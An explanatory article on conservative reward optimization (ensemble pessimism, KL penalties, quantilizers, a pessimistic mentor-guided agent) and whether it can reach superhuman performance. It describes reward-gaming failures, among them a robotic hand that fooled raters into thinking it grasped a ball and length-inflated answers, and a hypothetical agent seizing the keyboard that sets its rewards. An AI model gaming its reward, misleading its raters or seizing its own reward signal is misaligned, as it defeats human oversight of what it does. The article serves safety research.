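# Whether conservative reward optimization can scale to superhuman systems

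## What it means to optimize a learned reward conservatively

Conservative reward optimization is a family of methods for training or steering an AI system on a score that may be wrong. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a summary good or a plan sound, so developers fit a scoring function to human judgments and then search for outputs that score well. The fitted function is an approximation, and a hard enough search tends to find outputs whose scores are too high. Conservative methods restrain the search by lowering scores that are doubtful or by keeping the system near behaviour that people already trust. It is still disputed whether a system restrained in this way can become much more capable than the people whose judgments it learned from.

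### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the basic recipe to modern neural networks. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which clip was better. A neural network, the reward model, then learned to give each clip a number r that predicts those choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of chess ratings:

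P(a person prefers x to y) = exp r(x) / (exp r(x) + exp r(y))

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A lead of 1 point means a 73 percent chance that the person prefers x, and a lead of 3 points means 95 percent. Training fits the network's predicted probabilities to the recorded choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the system itself (its "policy") to produce behaviour with a high r. Developers of language models do the same with pairs of written answers and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A simpler alternative, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers to a prompt from the unchanged policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest.

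A learned reward is attractive because it requires little human feedback. Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1 percent of their agents' interactions with the environment. As a result, nearly every score the agent trains on is an extrapolation that no person has checked. This score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the value people actually want.

### Why the highest score misleads

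Suppose first that the extrapolations contain only noise and no systematic mistake. Choosing the top scorer still leads to overestimating its value, as *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described for decision analysis. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces the paper's illustration, in which three options are each worth exactly zero and each estimate has an unbiased, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, even though the chosen option is worth zero. An option is more likely to have the highest estimate when its error is positive, so choosing on that basis introduces a bias that no single estimate had.

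Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put the same effect into a formula. If the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. With noise as variable as quality itself, half of every apparent gain is real. That is a disappointment, though hardly a danger, because more searching still yields more of what people want.

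Overoptimization is worse because the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues observed this in experiments that used a large reward model in place of human raters. Simple noise cannot make the true reward fall, so they looked to a different kind of error. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model scores length as quality, and the search makes answers far longer than is useful. Accuracy on ordinary data offers little protection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a noiseless case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on its data. The treatment this model ranks best has a predicted outcome comparable to the best achievable one, but a real outcome of zero.

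### The reliable region

The reliable region is the set of outputs or plans on which the learned reward is close to the true reward. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) assume that a reward model approximates the true reward on typical answers from the language model it scores. They explain that best-of-n can fail because a larger n turns up more atypical answers. A low average error can hide large errors on rare outputs. If a system proposes a strange plan once in a hundred times, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points, the average error grows by only a tenth of a point, but a search for the top score will choose that plan every time it appears.

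In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task and model size, varying only the random seeds. On held-out summarization data, the accuracies of models of the same size had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

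No method can directly locate the boundary of the region where a learned reward is reliable, because that would require the true reward, which is unavailable. Every conservative method therefore relies on a stand-in for that boundary. Some use a measure of unfamiliarity, such as disagreement among reward models, and others use distance from trusted behavior. Much of the argument over whether conservative optimization scales is about how well these stand-ins track the boundary.

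### Discounting a doubtful score

Take three plans for the same task. Plan A is routine, plan B is somewhat ambitious, and plan C is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the values that the true reward might plausibly have. The most direct form of conservatism subtracts a multiple of it:

score = estimated reward − λ × uncertainty

| Plan | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2.5 |
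|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 | 5.75 | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | −2.5 |

An ordinary optimizer has λ at 0 and picks plan C. The system still picks C when λ is below 0.75, but it picks B between 0.75 and 2, and the routine plan A above 2. At λ = 1 it picks B, and whether that is wise depends on C's true value, which the system does not know. B is worth 3 points less than C if C is really worth 10, and 5 points more if C is really worth 2.

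Scoring plans by a low or worst-case estimate in this way is called pessimism, and its versions differ in how they measure uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues score each answer with an ensemble of five reward models and subtract the standard deviation of the five scores from their mean. Yu and colleagues train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then use its error as the measure of uncertainty, since the error is larger on unfamiliar answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, subtract the variance of an ensemble's scores from their mean. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it penalizes large disagreements far more heavily. With λ at 1, the variance rule gives the three plans scores of 5.75, 6 and −15, and C scores highest only when λ is below 0.125.

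Coste and colleagues also tested a rule with no λ to tune, which is to take the worst case over the ensemble:

score = the lowest score that any of the reward models gives

They reason that inflated scores cannot help a plan as long as at least one member of the ensemble does not overrate it. Whether this rule selects plan C depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose four of five reward models give C 12.5 and the fifth gives it 0. The mean is 10, the standard deviation is 5, and the worst case is 0, so C is rejected. Now suppose one model gives C 20 and the other four give it 7.5. The mean and standard deviation are unchanged, but the worst case is now 7.5. C wins, because five scores with B's mean and standard deviation cannot have a minimum above 6.5. The rule can therefore reject a plan because of a single low score, but it does not penalize a plan for a single high one. The scores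 also need a common zero point. Bradley-Terry training leaves that point arbitrary for each prompt, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to the training objective to fix it before taking the minimum was meaningful.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives a more general version, which seeks the policy with the best worst-case performance across all reward model parameters in a confidence set around the best fit.

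These rules are more closely related than they look. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a probability distribution over rewards and let an imaginary adversary shift it towards low values, at a price set by a parameter τ (they write β). The resulting score is

−τ log E[exp(−r/τ)]

When τ is very large, the adversary has almost no effect and the score is close to the plain mean. As τ shrinks to zero, the score approaches the worst case. For a bell-shaped distribution, the score equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the variance rule with λ fixed at 1/(2τ). Among the three plans, B and C tie at τ = 4, and C scores lower than B when τ is smaller. The derivation also shows that the variance rule can fail when the distribution is lopsided. In the case of the lone sceptic, the rule gave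 C a score of −15, although the lowest score from the five reward models was 0.

All of these rules depend on roughly accurate uncertainty estimates. Eisenstein and colleagues found wordy, unresponsive answers that every member of an ensemble scored highly. If the five reward models share a mistake about plan C, its estimated uncertainty might be 0.5 instead of 5. Its score at λ = 1 would then be 9.5, and the cautious system would pick it.

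### Staying near trusted behaviour

The other approach leaves the estimated reward alone and limits how far the system may move from a base policy, usually a model that imitates human work. RLHF commonly does this with a KL penalty. The system maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(system ‖ base policy)

where the KL divergence is the average, over the system's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier the system makes each output than the base policy does. The best solution has a simple form: multiply the base policy's probability for each output by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

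Suppose the base policy picks plan A 60 percent of the time, B 39 percent and C 1 percent. With β at 1, the optimized system picks them about 27, 48 and 25 percent of the time. Doubling β lowers C to about 6 percent, and halving it raises C to about 90 percent. This calculation does not use the plans' uncertainties of 0.5, 1 and 5. The KL penalty holds plan C down because the base policy rarely picks it, and would do so just as strongly if everyone knew C to be excellent. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a KL penalty does not address the reward model's errors directly, and that developers want the system to depart from the base policy when the improvement is certain. Gao and colleagues worry that the penalty can also restrain too little, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially without using much KL.

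A quantilizer replaces the penalty with a lottery. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The rule, as Ryan Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, restates it, is to

return a random action from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by expected utility.

With q at 0.1 and the base policy above, the top tenth consists of C's 1 percent and 9 of B's 39 percentage points, so the quantilizer picks C 10 percent of the time and B 90 percent. With q at 0.01, it always picks C. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, and its guarantee on expected cost follows from this limit. Quantilizers are the best-known form of mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without searching as hard as possible for the best-scoring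 plan.

### Three senses of "superhuman"

A superhuman system is better than the best people at some task. Whether conservatism allows that depends on what "better" involves, and people who disagree about the question often have different cases in mind.

Some superhuman work is work that people could produce but rarely do. A system that writes a thousand drafts at the level of a competent professional and returns the best one may beat almost every professional, though any of them might have written that draft on a very good day. A base policy that imitates people already gives such work some probability, so a KL penalty or a quantilizer can reach it. Success then depends on how far into the upper tail of human work the reward model's ranking can be trusted, since the highest-scoring draft in a thousand may be the one whose score is most inflated by the model's error rather than the best one.

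People can recognize good performance on other tasks that they can't do themselves. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for such tasks. They trained a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips without a demonstration, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. Recognition helps only if people see the new behaviour. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. For this sense, the question is whether human judgments can enlarge the reliable region as fast as the system improves. If people examine plan C and its uncertainty falls from 5 to 1 while the estimate stays at 10, C scores 9 at λ = 1 and a cautious system will choose it. But a cautious system seldom proposes plans like C, so someone has to arrange for people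 to examine them.

People cannot evaluate some work unaided, such as a plan whose consequences no expert can trace, so their comparisons of it may be wrong. Gao and colleagues distinguish this problem from the overoptimization they measured, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. If people can misjudge whether a hand is holding a ball, they will presumably misjudge much harder things. More data of the same kind makes the problem worse, because reward models that learn from the same mistaken raters will agree with one another, and their agreement will look like certainty. For such work, the questions are whether any source of reward stays correct where unaided judgment fails, and whether a cautious system without one would decline the work or approve it for the wrong reasons.

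## The view that caution holds a system near what people can judge

In the running example, plan C is unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and it also has the highest estimated reward. If that pairing is typical of very capable systems, caution will cost them their best ideas. The argument runs as follows:

1. A reward learned from human judgments is reliable only on plans close to ones that people have judged.
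2. A conservative system avoids plans on which its reward may be unreliable.
3. The best superhuman plans are unlike anything that people have judged.
4. Therefore a conservative system passes over the best superhuman plans.

The conclusion applies only to the best plans. A system could pass over all of them and still outperform people, so the argument needs some account of how much performance the system gives up.

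The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make a closely related argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They describe the usual source of reward as "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges whether an action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. They argue that this usually imposes "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. Their argument applies to every system with such a reward, whether or not it is cautious. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, applies similar reasoning to one cautious method. It concludes that a quantilizer built on a model of human actions is probably about as safe as a human but not much more powerful.

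The problem gets worse as systems become more capable. Suppose that a plan at distance d from anything people have judged has an estimated reward of 6 + d and an uncertainty of d²/4. If λ, the weight on uncertainty, is 1, the plan's score is 6 + d − d²/4, which peaks at 7 when d is 2. A system that can search only as far as d = 2 will choose the same plan as one that can search a hundred times as far, so the extra ability is wasted.

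This result depends on how fast uncertainty grows. If the uncertainty were d/2 instead, the score would be 6 + d/2, and a cautious system would choose the plan with the largest d it could find. The ceiling argument therefore holds only if uncertainty grows faster than value as plans become less familiar. Showing that good plans are unfamiliar is not enough.

### What pessimism guarantees

Offline reinforcement learning deals with a similar problem, choosing good actions using only a fixed set of records, with no chance to try anything new. Researchers have proved a limit on how much a pessimistic system can lose in this setting. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) covers plans with many steps, but the core of its proof fits in one line when there is a single choice to make.

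Write r(a) for the true reward of plan a and r̂(a) for its estimate, and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than G(a). A pessimistic system picks the plan p with the highest value of r̂ − G. Then for every alternative a,

r(p) ≥ r̂(p) − G(p) ≥ r̂(a) − G(a) ≥ r(a) − 2G(a)

The first step holds because the estimate for p is at most G(p) too high. The second holds because the system preferred p to a, and the third because the estimate for a is at most G(a) too low. So the chosen plan is worth at least as much as any alternative minus twice the uncertainty about that alternative.

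The uncertainty about p itself has dropped out, and this is what pessimism buys. An ordinary optimizer picks the plan m with the highest estimate, and the same steps give only

r(m) ≥ r(a) − G(a) − G(m)

Here G(m) can be very large, since a search for high estimates tends to find plans with large estimation errors. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Each of the others gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the records contain one trial each of ten of these other actions, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of them gave a reward of 1. An ordinary optimizer will then prefer that action to the one that always gives 1/2. A penalty that shrinks as an action is tried more often prevents this mistake.

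For plans with many steps, Jin and colleagues prove that the total loss is at most twice the sum of the uncertainties along the path that the best possible plan would take. The proof assumes that, with high probability, G bounds the errors everywhere. An ensemble of reward models that share a mistake would violate this assumption, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

Now treat the uncertainties of the three plans as firm limits on error.

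| Plan | Estimated reward | G | Possible true reward | Pessimistic score | Most that the chosen plan, B, can lose to it under the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 to 6.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 6 to 8 | 6 | – |
| C | 10 | 5 | 5 to 15 | 5 | 10 |

The system picks B, which guarantees a reward of at least 6. Its guarantee is tight relative to A and almost worthless relative to C. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound on performance, in that the system does nearly as well as any plan that its data cover well. The derivation puts no upper limit on r(p). B may be worth 8 and C only 5, in which case caution has not reduced the reward. An upper limit follows only if the better plans are also the uncertain ones, which is the third premise and which the mathematics neither proves nor rules out.

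How much the system gives up also depends on how well it measures its uncertainty. If a sharper analysis showed C's estimate could be wrong by only 3 points, C would score 7 and the system would choose it. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review of the theory, calls one standard penalty overly pessimistic because it assumes the largest possible spread of outcomes. A penalty based on the spread in the data is smaller where outcomes vary little. Some of the apparent ceiling may therefore come from crude penalties, which better statistics can fix.

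Judged by the largest possible loss, the ordinary optimizer in the table made a better choice than the pessimistic one. Picking B could lose as much as 9 points, if B is worth 6 and C is worth 15. Picking C could lose at most 3, if C is worth 5 and B is worth 8. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for one-step problems with a fixed dataset: optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules all meet the usual standard of worst-case optimality. To justify pessimism, the paper introduces a different standard that accounts for how hard it was to predict the value of the best option.

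A simple rule of this kind divides each loss by the uncertainty about whichever plan was really best. The worst case is then 1.8 for B and 3 for C, so pessimism does better, and the theorem ensures that a pessimistic system never exceeds 2. The rule discounts the loss when a system misses a plan that its data could not show to be best. Someone who holds the ceiling view can fairly answer that the superhuman plans are the ones missed in this way.

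### How much of the limit comes from the data

How much better could a system without the caution do with the same records? Rashidinejad and colleagues measure how well the records cover the best action by a number C*, which in the one-step case is one divided by the best action's share of the records. With N records and rewards between 0 and 1, the pessimistic rule's expected loss is of the order of √(C*/N), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Bringing √(C*/N) down to 0.1 takes 200 records if the best action makes up half of them, and a million if it makes up one in 10,000.

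Rashidinejad and colleagues give an action that never appears in the records an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1, so any action with a reasonable record will beat it. They also point out that as the weight on the penalty grows without limit, the rule ends up picking whichever action appears most often. Extreme caution therefore turns into imitation of the most common behaviour, which clearly confirms the second premise.

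But they also prove that, when C* is 2 or more, no method using the same records can improve on the pessimistic rule's worst case by more than a logarithmic factor. Jin and colleagues have a similar result for a class of many-step problems. Every algorithm has problems in that class on which its loss is at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the best plan's path.

The same holds for language models that choose among their own answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider any method that samples answers from a base policy and scores them with an imperfect reward model. Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the base policy's answers, and let C be one divided by the probability that the base policy gives the best answer. For any such method, there are cases in which the loss is at least

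¼ × √C × ε

For a reward model with a typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this lower limit is 0.01 if the base policy gives the best answer one time in 16, and 0.25 if it gives the best answer one time in 10,000. The limit is higher in the second case because the reward model could be wrong by a full point about the best answer and perfect on all the others, and its typical error would still be only 0.01. Huang and colleagues also construct a pessimistic method that achieves the best performance possible in their setting, up to constant factors.

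So the argument depends much more on the first premise than on the second. Removing the caution lets a system choose plan C but gives it no information about whether C is any good. These are worst-case results, though, and a bold system may do much better in ordinary cases if learned rewards extrapolate well. The theorems don't show how often that happens.

### Plans that nobody has carried out

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a plan can be new while every part of it is familiar. In a simpler case, the best option is only uncommon. If doctors have given one treatment to 900 patients, of whom 40 percent recovered, and another to 100 similar patients, of whom 70 percent recovered, their overall success rate is 43 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use is about 0.05 for the first treatment and 0.15 for the second, so the pessimistic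 scores are 0.35 and 0.55. The cautious system therefore always prescribes the second treatment and does far better than the doctors it learned from. Jin and colleagues make the general point that a pessimistic learner can outperform the policy that produced its data, as long as the data contain enough of the good actions.

On tasks with many steps, a pessimistic system can do better than any attempt it learned from. If a task has ten independent parts, each with one excellent option that people choose a tenth of the time, a flawless attempt would occur once in ten billion, so probably nobody has ever seen one. But a thousand recorded attempts would contain each excellent option about 100 times, so the system can learn all ten and combine them. The bound that Jin and colleagues prove allows for this because it depends on how well the data cover each step of the best plan, not on whether any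 single record contains the whole plan.

That reasoning needs the value of the whole to be the sum of its parts. In engineering or politics the parts interact, and a combination of ten familiar steps may have consequences that no record of the separate steps would reveal. Still, the example shows that a system confined to well-covered steps can produce superhuman work, at least on tasks that break up neatly. (A pessimistic Bayesian agent with a human mentor, the subject of *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), offers a different route past human performance.)

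### What Go shows about the third premise

The best-known evidence that superhuman plans lie far from human ones comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retrospective, its first neural network learned to predict human moves by training on 30 million positions from strong players' games. The program then trained by playing against itself. Silver and colleagues (2016), who introduced AlphaGo, write that this second stage adjusted the program "towards the correct goal of winning games" rather than predicting human moves.

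Google estimated that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. According to Soha's *Từ "Nước đi 37" chấn động toàn cầu*, commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

A system that had to stay close to human play would hardly ever have made AlphaGo's Move 37. Under a KL penalty of strength β, a move that people play 1 time in 10,000 becomes as likely as one they play half the time only if its reward is higher by about 8.5β. AlphaGo's own search also favoured moves that people were likely to play, though less strongly. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a blog post, infers that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome the low probability that a person would play it.

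A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with random moves and learned by playing itself, and after three days it beat an older version by 100 games to 0, as SMARTmania reports. This shows that a system can reach superhuman play without human games. The two programs differed in other ways too, so the score doesn't tell us how much of the improvement came from dropping those games.

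The figure of 1 in 10,000 estimates how likely a person is to play a move, and people sometimes find brilliant moves that are this unlikely. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game had the same estimated probability, and it won him that game. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that the best plans can be ones people would very rarely choose, but on its own it is weak evidence that they lie beyond human reach.

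A more serious objection is that Go has an exact reward. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that the game has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, win or lose. AlphaGo had to estimate who would win from an unfinished position, but every game it played against itself ended in a correct result that could improve those estimates. A pessimistic version with the same feedback could have played enough games to become confident about moves like move 37, and its penalty on them would have shrunk. Go therefore shows the limits of human examples, but it provides no evidence that caution about a learned reward would have kept AlphaGo at a human level.

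Suppose instead that DeepMind had trained a reward model on the first impressions of professional players. The commentators thought move 37 was an error, so the reward model would probably have given it a low score, and even an optimizer with no caution would have avoided it. This is the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe. Removing the caution would not raise it, but a better source of reward would help, such as the result of the game or, in other fields, a proof checker or a test suite.

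### What people do and what people can judge

Move 37 also shows the difference between limiting a system to what people would do and limiting it to what they can judge, which the ceiling argument tends to conflate. Fan Hui, the European champion, found the move odd at first and then beautiful. "It's not a human move," he said, in a *Wired* report quoted by the blogger rfmcdonald. He would not have played it, but he came to see that it was good. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train a simulated backflip, which people could recognize as good but could not demonstrate.

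| | People can judge it | People cannot judge it unaided |
|---|---|---|
| **People often do it** | Summarizing a short article | Giving fluent medical advice that rests on a false claim the rater cannot check |
| **People rarely or never do it** | Playing move 37, once the game has unfolded | Carrying out a plan whose consequences no expert can trace |

A KL penalty or a quantilizer restricts a system according to the rows of this table. It discourages move 37, which people could have learned to appreciate, and allows the bad medical advice, because people often write such things. The columns matter more for staying where the reward is reliable. A penalty on uncertainty is meant to follow them, but does so imperfectly. For instance, the measure that Yu and colleagues use rises with unfamiliarity, so it still penalizes a strange answer that is easy to judge.

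Human feedback can correct that, because the penalty on strange answers can fall once people have rated a few of them. The first premise of the ceiling argument concerns plans close to those people *have* judged, and in that form it is plausible at any given moment. But the set of judged plans grows whenever someone judges a new one. The ceiling would be permanent only if the best plans were beyond what people *can* judge, even with time to study them and see how they turn out. Far fewer plans are that hard to judge, and people can judge move 37 when given that time.

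In practice, the difficulty is that the value of an action can take time to become clear. The commentators needed about a hundred more moves to see the value of the stone, and they could safely wait because a bad move would only have lost AlphaGo a game. The results of a new drug may take years to come in. People have to judge an irreversible plan before anyone carries it out, so the reward model may have only experts' first impressions to learn from.

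## The view that a pessimistic agent can outperform its human mentor

In the ceiling argument, a cautious system works from a fixed set of human judgments. A system could instead keep learning while it acts, and ask a trusted person to take over when it is unsure. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed an idealized agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They proved that it eventually does at least as well as the person, its mentor. They also proved that with enough pessimism it probably never causes certain events for the first time, including disasters its designers never thought of. They offer only informal arguments about whether it would do much better than a human mentor.

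### Pessimism about the whole world

The agent acts in one long sequence of steps. At each step it takes an action, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It has a collection of world-models, each of which uses the full history and a possible next action to give probabilities for the next observation and reward. The methods in the earlier sections dealt only with uncertainty about how to score an output, while these world-models also cover uncertainty about what the agent's actions will do.

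The agent starts with a prior probability for each world-model and updates these by Bayes' rule, so that models which predict well gain weight. To choose a policy, it ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers set. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among those models:

chosen policy = argmax over π of [ min over ν in the top set of V(π, ν) ]

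Here V(π, ν) is the discounted future reward that model ν predicts for policy π, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic". Suppose it has three world-models that assign the following values to plans A, B and C.

| Plan | Model 1 (90%) | Model 2 (7%) | Model 3 (3%) | Worst case, β = 0.85 | Worst case, β = 0.95 | Worst case, β = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
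| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The agent picks C at the lowest β, B at the middle one and A at the highest. An agent that averaged over the models would value C at 0.92 and choose it. At β = 0.95, the second model counts as much as the first, despite its 7 percent weight, and the third has no effect.

The agent's hypotheses cover rewards as well as consequences, which matters for wireheading, a failure in which an agent seizes control of its own reward. Suppose operators type in the agent's rewards at a keyboard. On one hypothesis, the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. On another, it is whatever number is entered. Both fit all the agent's experience, and an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent with the first hypothesis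 in its top set gives that plan a low value because it would displease the operators. If the first hypothesis has a probability of 10 percent, any β of 0.9 or more keeps it in the set. Cohen and Hutter present this as motivation for their design and do not claim to have settled the matter.

### When the mentor takes over

A purely pessimistic agent would seldom try anything new, so it would learn little. The mentor supplies the variety. At each step the agent draws one world-model at random according to its current beliefs, and likewise one guess about how the mentor behaves. It works out how much reward the mentor would earn if both guesses were right, and hands over the decision if

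mentor's estimated value > worst-case value of the agent's own policy + a random positive number

If the random number is uniform between 0 and 2, a mentor who looks better by 0.2 takes over with 10 percent probability. The agent also hands control to the mentor whenever every policy has a worst-case value of 0. The designers keep all actual rewards above some positive minimum so that this happens only finitely many times.

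In this design, the mentor sets a minimum level of performance, while safety comes from the agent's pessimism. In many other schemes, the mentor watches for danger and steps in. But Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who would never stumble into a complicated disaster may still fail to recognize one that a machine is causing.

An agent that aims to do better than its mentor faces a problem that Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. An agent guaranteed to find the best policy in every environment would have to risk taking either action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents with this stronger guarantee in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically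 Optimal Agent*, and Cohen and Hutter conclude from that work that the guarantee rules out safe behaviour.

### Why it catches up with the mentor

The performance theorem compares the pessimistic policy with the mentor's policy from whatever situation the agent is in. With probability 1, the mentor does not stay ahead by any fixed margin in the long run.

The proof begins with the fact that a world-model loses weight in the agent's beliefs if it keeps predicting badly. Any model that keeps a fixed share of the weight must therefore come to predict the results of the agent's actual behaviour correctly. Eventually every model in the top set does so, and the worst-case value of the agent's own policy approaches its true value.

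Suppose the mentor stayed better than the agent by some margin forever. The agent would keep deferring to the mentor with a probability that never shrank to zero, and would see the results of the mentor's actions. Its top models would come to predict accurately what happens when it copies the mentor for one step, then two, and so on. The agent can choose to copy the mentor, and it already picks the option with the best worst case, so the mentor's advantage couldn't come from those steps. It would have to come from steps further and further away. But with a discount factor of 0.99, everything 1,000 or more steps ahead makes up less than one part in 20,000 of a policy's value, so the margin cannot last.

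Requests to the mentor become rarer for the same reason, since their probability depends on how much better the mentor might be. That probability approaches zero over time, but this doesn't limit the total number of requests. For example, an agent that asked with probability 1/t at step t would still ask infinitely often.

### Why it leaves unprecedented events alone

For any event E that has never happened, we can define a doom model, which makes the same predictions as the true world-model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence gathered before E happens can distinguish the two models, so if the doom model starts with a millionth of the true model's probability, it keeps that ratio until E happens.

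If the doom model's probability is above 1 − β, it must be in the top set, because the models outside the set have a total probability below 1 − β. Every plan that would cause E then has a worst case of 0. The agent either prefers some other plan or, if there is none, hands over to the mentor. The remaining risk is that misleading evidence temporarily lowers the true model's probability, and the doom model's with it. The chance that this probability ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c, which leads to the theorem:

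P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true model μ, and c_E is the ratio of the doom model's prior probability to that of μ. Their product is therefore the doom model's prior probability.

The theorem requires only that a program can detect E within the computing limits that define the agent's world-models. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even think of it. In a forum post on *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of such an event. The theorem covers actions that cause E immediately. Taking an action that will probably lead to E later is itself an event, so the theorem can cover that too, but detecting it may take more computation.

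So as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that its mentor would never take. This doesn't rule out actions the mentor would take only rarely, so the agent could still play AlphaGo's move 37 if its mentor would play it one time in 10,000. KL penalties serve the same purpose with less computation, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) later demonstrated a weakness in them.

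### A mentor who flips coins

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent beats its mentor in one toy case. The mentor chooses between heads and tails with a fair coin. Heads always gives a reward of 1 and tails always gives 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4.

An agent that alternated strictly between heads and tails would earn the same average reward as the mentor, but the performance theorem applies at every moment, and discounting gives early rewards more weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating from a tails onwards is worth about 0.737, below the mentor's 0.75. To avoid repeatedly falling below the mentor, the agent has to choose heads more often than tails. An outside observer would eventually become 99 percent certain that the coin was biased, whatever the value of β, so even extreme pessimism does not turn the agent into a copy of its mentor.

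The proven improvement is tiny. With the same discount factor, the proof guarantees only that the agent picks heads about 51 percent of the time, for an average reward of 0.755. The agent may well do much better, because its top models will soon predict the same reward for heads. But this is an easy case, because the mentor constantly tries both actions and the agent only has to avoid a mistake that the mentor makes half the time.

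### Patterns that people miss

In an appendix to the paper, Cohen and Hutter ask why anyone should prefer this agent to one that simply imitates the mentor, if both would reach about the same level. They answer that the agent will plausibly do significantly better than some mentors, and they give two informal reasons.

One argument for this view starts with an agent that has no pessimism, which is close to optimal by definition. People do not act optimally, so this agent should do much better than them on most tasks. If performance does not drop suddenly as β rises, more pessimistic agents should still "modestly exceed a human mentor". But sudden drops are easy to construct. In the table, raising β from 0.85 to 0.95 brings in a new model all at once, and the agent switches from plan C, to which its most probable model assigns a value of 1, to a plan with a value of 0.7 under the same model.

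The other reason applies when the mentor is human. A 99 percent pessimistic agent should act on any pattern that its evidence makes more than 99 percent certain, so how well it does depends on how often people overlook patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real, given what they have observed. Cohen and Hutter "hesitantly" say that this happens very often. For example, the doctors in the previous section usually prescribed the worse of two treatments, even though the gap in recovery rates was so large that it was very unlikely to be chance.

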